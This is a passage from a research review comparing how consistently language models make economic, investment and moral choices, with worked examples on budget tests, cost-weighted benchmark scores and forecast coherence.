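| Llama-3.1-8B, sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
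| Qwen2.5-7B, sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

People average between 0.881 and 0.980 on comparable risk tasks, and between 0.860 and 0.967 on sharing tasks. Qwen was therefore at least as consistent as most human groups when it answered one question at a time, but less consistent than any of them when it answered all the risk questions at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model has less opportunity to reason step by step when all the questions are in a single prompt.

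Telling the models to act as a particular kind of person, such as a mathematician, had no significant effect on their consistency. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports the opposite, that a model acting as a biotechnology expert had an index of only 0.13 and one acting as an economist had 0.30. Wen's evidence is weak, because the paper also attributes a score of 0.873 to Chen and colleagues' GPT, while Andrews gives scores above 0.997 for the same experiment.

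All these results apply to particular models and prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the underlying theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, and it isn't obvious that a language model is a single agent. A model asked to play a cautious pensioner and then a gambler should presumably choose differently. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, and counting a violation when rewording a question changes the answer enough to create a contradiction.

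### Rankings and odds

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve language models with short menus instead of budgets. The models chose between investments described by expected return and risk, and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve scored a perfect 1.000 for preferring an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their scores for transitivity, meaning the absence of cycles, ranged from 0.857 to 1.000.

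The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, with scores from 0.122 to 0.920. This test is stricter than the consistency condition for menus. Suppose a model picks investment A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. Adding a third, clearly worse investment should not change those odds. If they change to 4 to 1, the model fails the test, even though A is still its most likely choice. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that such shifts in the odds changed the preferred option only when the model was nearly indifferent.

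The order of the options also affected the models' choices. When the two investments were identical, a model that ignored order would have chosen each position half the time and scored 1, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting each pair in both orders before testing for cycles. Someone who asks a model for investment advice usually asks only once, so the advice may be less consistent than the transitivity scores suggest.

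The order of presentation also affects moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in the seriousness of the situation and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. No model had a ranking that fitted in all 12 sets. GPT-5.2 came closest with 10, and in six of those it chose the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time.

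Language models may be more consistent when they reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on the axioms of expected utility. According to Andrews' summary, violations were widespread, but models that used additional reasoning tokens satisfied the axioms substantially more often. The single-letter answers in Buchanan and Foster's experiment may therefore understate how consistent a model is when it reasons first.

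### What a high consistency score is worth

A very simple program can get a perfect score on the budget test. Suppose one account in the risk task pays €2 per point and the other pays €1, with each account paying the higher rate in half the rounds. The random draw gives each account a 50% chance of paying out.

| Rule | Average earnings per round | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|
| Put everything in the better account | €100 | 1 |
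| Put half the points in each account | €75 | 1 |
| Always put everything in the first account | €75 | 1 |
| Put everything in the worse account | €50 | 0.5 |

The first three rules are perfectly consistent, but only the first earns as much as possible. The second, which uses fixed shares like Rubinstein's shopper, could suit a cautious saver, who would receive either €100 or €50 instead of €200 or nothing. The third rule doesn't depend on the rates at all, yet it gets the same score on the index as the first two.

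The fourth rule is like the courier robot with the sign error, which passed the ordinary consistency test. The rule fails the budget test because Afriat's theorem requires a utility function that increases with the amount of each good, so the budget test includes a small part of a performance measure.

A low consistency score is more informative than a high one. By any measure of success that values more food and stays the same on both days, the shopper wasted at least a quarter of one day's budget. If the measure rates Tuesday's basket at least as highly as Monday's, she could have done as well on Monday for €9. Otherwise she could have done better on Tuesday for €9. But a low score doesn't show that a better program exists for the same machine, since an agent with limited resources may have to accept some inconsistency.

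The investment experiment shows what a consistency score leaves out. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences by the formula

value = return − β × (return² + risk²),

where a larger β means more dislike of risk. They estimate β at 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 6% and a risk of 10%, and another has a return of 10% and a risk of 30%. The formula gives them values of 5.6 and 6.9 for Qwen, which should choose the riskier one, but 4.4 and −1.4 for Ministral, which should choose the safer one. Both models score above 0.95 for transitivity, and neither score says which choice suits the customer. Buchanan and Foster also show that a developer can train a model to have a chosen β, so a customer's attitude to risk could serve as the target.

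Andrews proposes using consistency to train models as well as to evaluate them, by penalising a model for every contradiction in its answers. He says this can't replace other training, because a perfectly consistent model may have terrible beliefs or goals. He cites work by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly satisfied the expected utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Later tests by other researchers found substantial inconsistency, so researchers still disagree about how coherent those goals are.

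### What a test of success has to specify

A success score depends on three choices by the tester: which tasks the agent faces and how often, how to score the results, and how much time or money the agent may use. Changing any of them can change which agent scores highest. In Pan and colleagues' video games, for example, the slower model usually won when the games paused for each decision, but did much worse than the faster one when they kept running. Reporting only the paused games would mislead anyone who needed an agent for a task that continues while the agent decides.

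Money can matter as much as time. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that can choose between cheap and expensive tools. If an agent spends C on a task with budget B, its score is

- R − λC if the answer is right and C is at most B,
- −λC if the answer is wrong and C is at most B,
- −∞ if C is more than B.

R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight on cost. In the benchmark, "economic rationality" means maximising the expected score. In this report's terms, that is instrumental rationality, because the tester sets R, λ and B, and the definition does not compare choices across menus.

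An example with invented numbers shows how much the weight on cost matters. A small model costs 1 and answers 60% of questions correctly, and a large one costs 8 and answers 95% correctly. An agent could also try the small model first and use the large one only if the first answer fails a check. Suppose this approach also answers 95% correctly and the reward is 10.

| Plan | Correct | Average cost | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 |
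|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Large model | 95% | 8 | 1.5 | −6.5 |
| Small model, then large if needed | 95% | 4.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Ranked by accuracy alone, the last two plans tie and the small model comes last. The combined plan is best when λ is 1, but the small model alone is best when λ is 2. If the budget for each question is 8, the combined plan is unacceptable because it sometimes uses 9.

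Comparing agents on accuracy alone therefore gives little guidance on which one to use. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, for example, a small model matched a large one on accuracy but was much cheaper to run.

Dividing a budget among several tasks is harder still. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives language models a set of problems and one shared budget, and finds that they struggle to use it well. Failures include spending so much on some problems that others get no attention, and running out before submitting an answer when stopping earlier would have left enough to submit one. A model could solve every problem separately and still do badly on this test, so its score on single problems is a poor guide to how it would handle a workload of several tasks.

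Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models can look irrational because people judge them by a different measure from the one used in training. A model trained to produce text that people approve of may do that very well and still give poor investment advice. This mismatch explains the low score, but the investor's measure is still the one that matters for the job.

### Testing both standards on the same system

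The best evidence that consistency and success go together comes from forecasting. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and, asked separately, a 60% chance of no rain. If it buys a bet on each at these prices, with the winning bet returning €1, it pays €1.20 and gets back €1, a certain loss of €0.20. Researchers often score forecasts by the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The model's total will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both forecasts to 50% would remove the contradiction and is certain to improve the total, to 0.50.

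Paleka and colleagues used this idea in a 2025 study that Andrews summarises. They asked language models for logically related forecasts and measured how much exploiting the inconsistencies was guaranteed to improve them. Even models that reasoned at length were substantially inconsistent, and the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Andrews also cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model to predict real events. Its forecasts became more consistent, although the training did not directly reward consistency.

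Even in forecasting, consistency does little to guarantee accuracy. A model that gives a 100% chance of rain and a 0% chance of no rain is perfectly consistent, but if the day is dry, its total error is 2, the worst possible.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring both consistency and success in choices. It scores language models on purchasing, scheduling and pricing problems. It also tests them on tasks with conflicting objectives, and reports how each model trades off the objectives and, separately, how reliable the model is. No study seems to have compared models' scores on the budget test with how well the same models do practical work.

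Results differ on whether more capable models are more consistent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the two large models stayed consistent in every format and the two small ones didn't, which suggests that consistency may improve with general ability. But in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.920 for independence of irrelevant alternatives, while GPT-4o scored 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.503. One possible reason is that Llama's choices among the investments were close to random, so it had only weak preferences for an extra option to change. An extra percentage point of return multiplied its odds of choosing an investment by only about 1.04, compared with about 4.4 for Gemma-4-31B, which had the lowest independence score.
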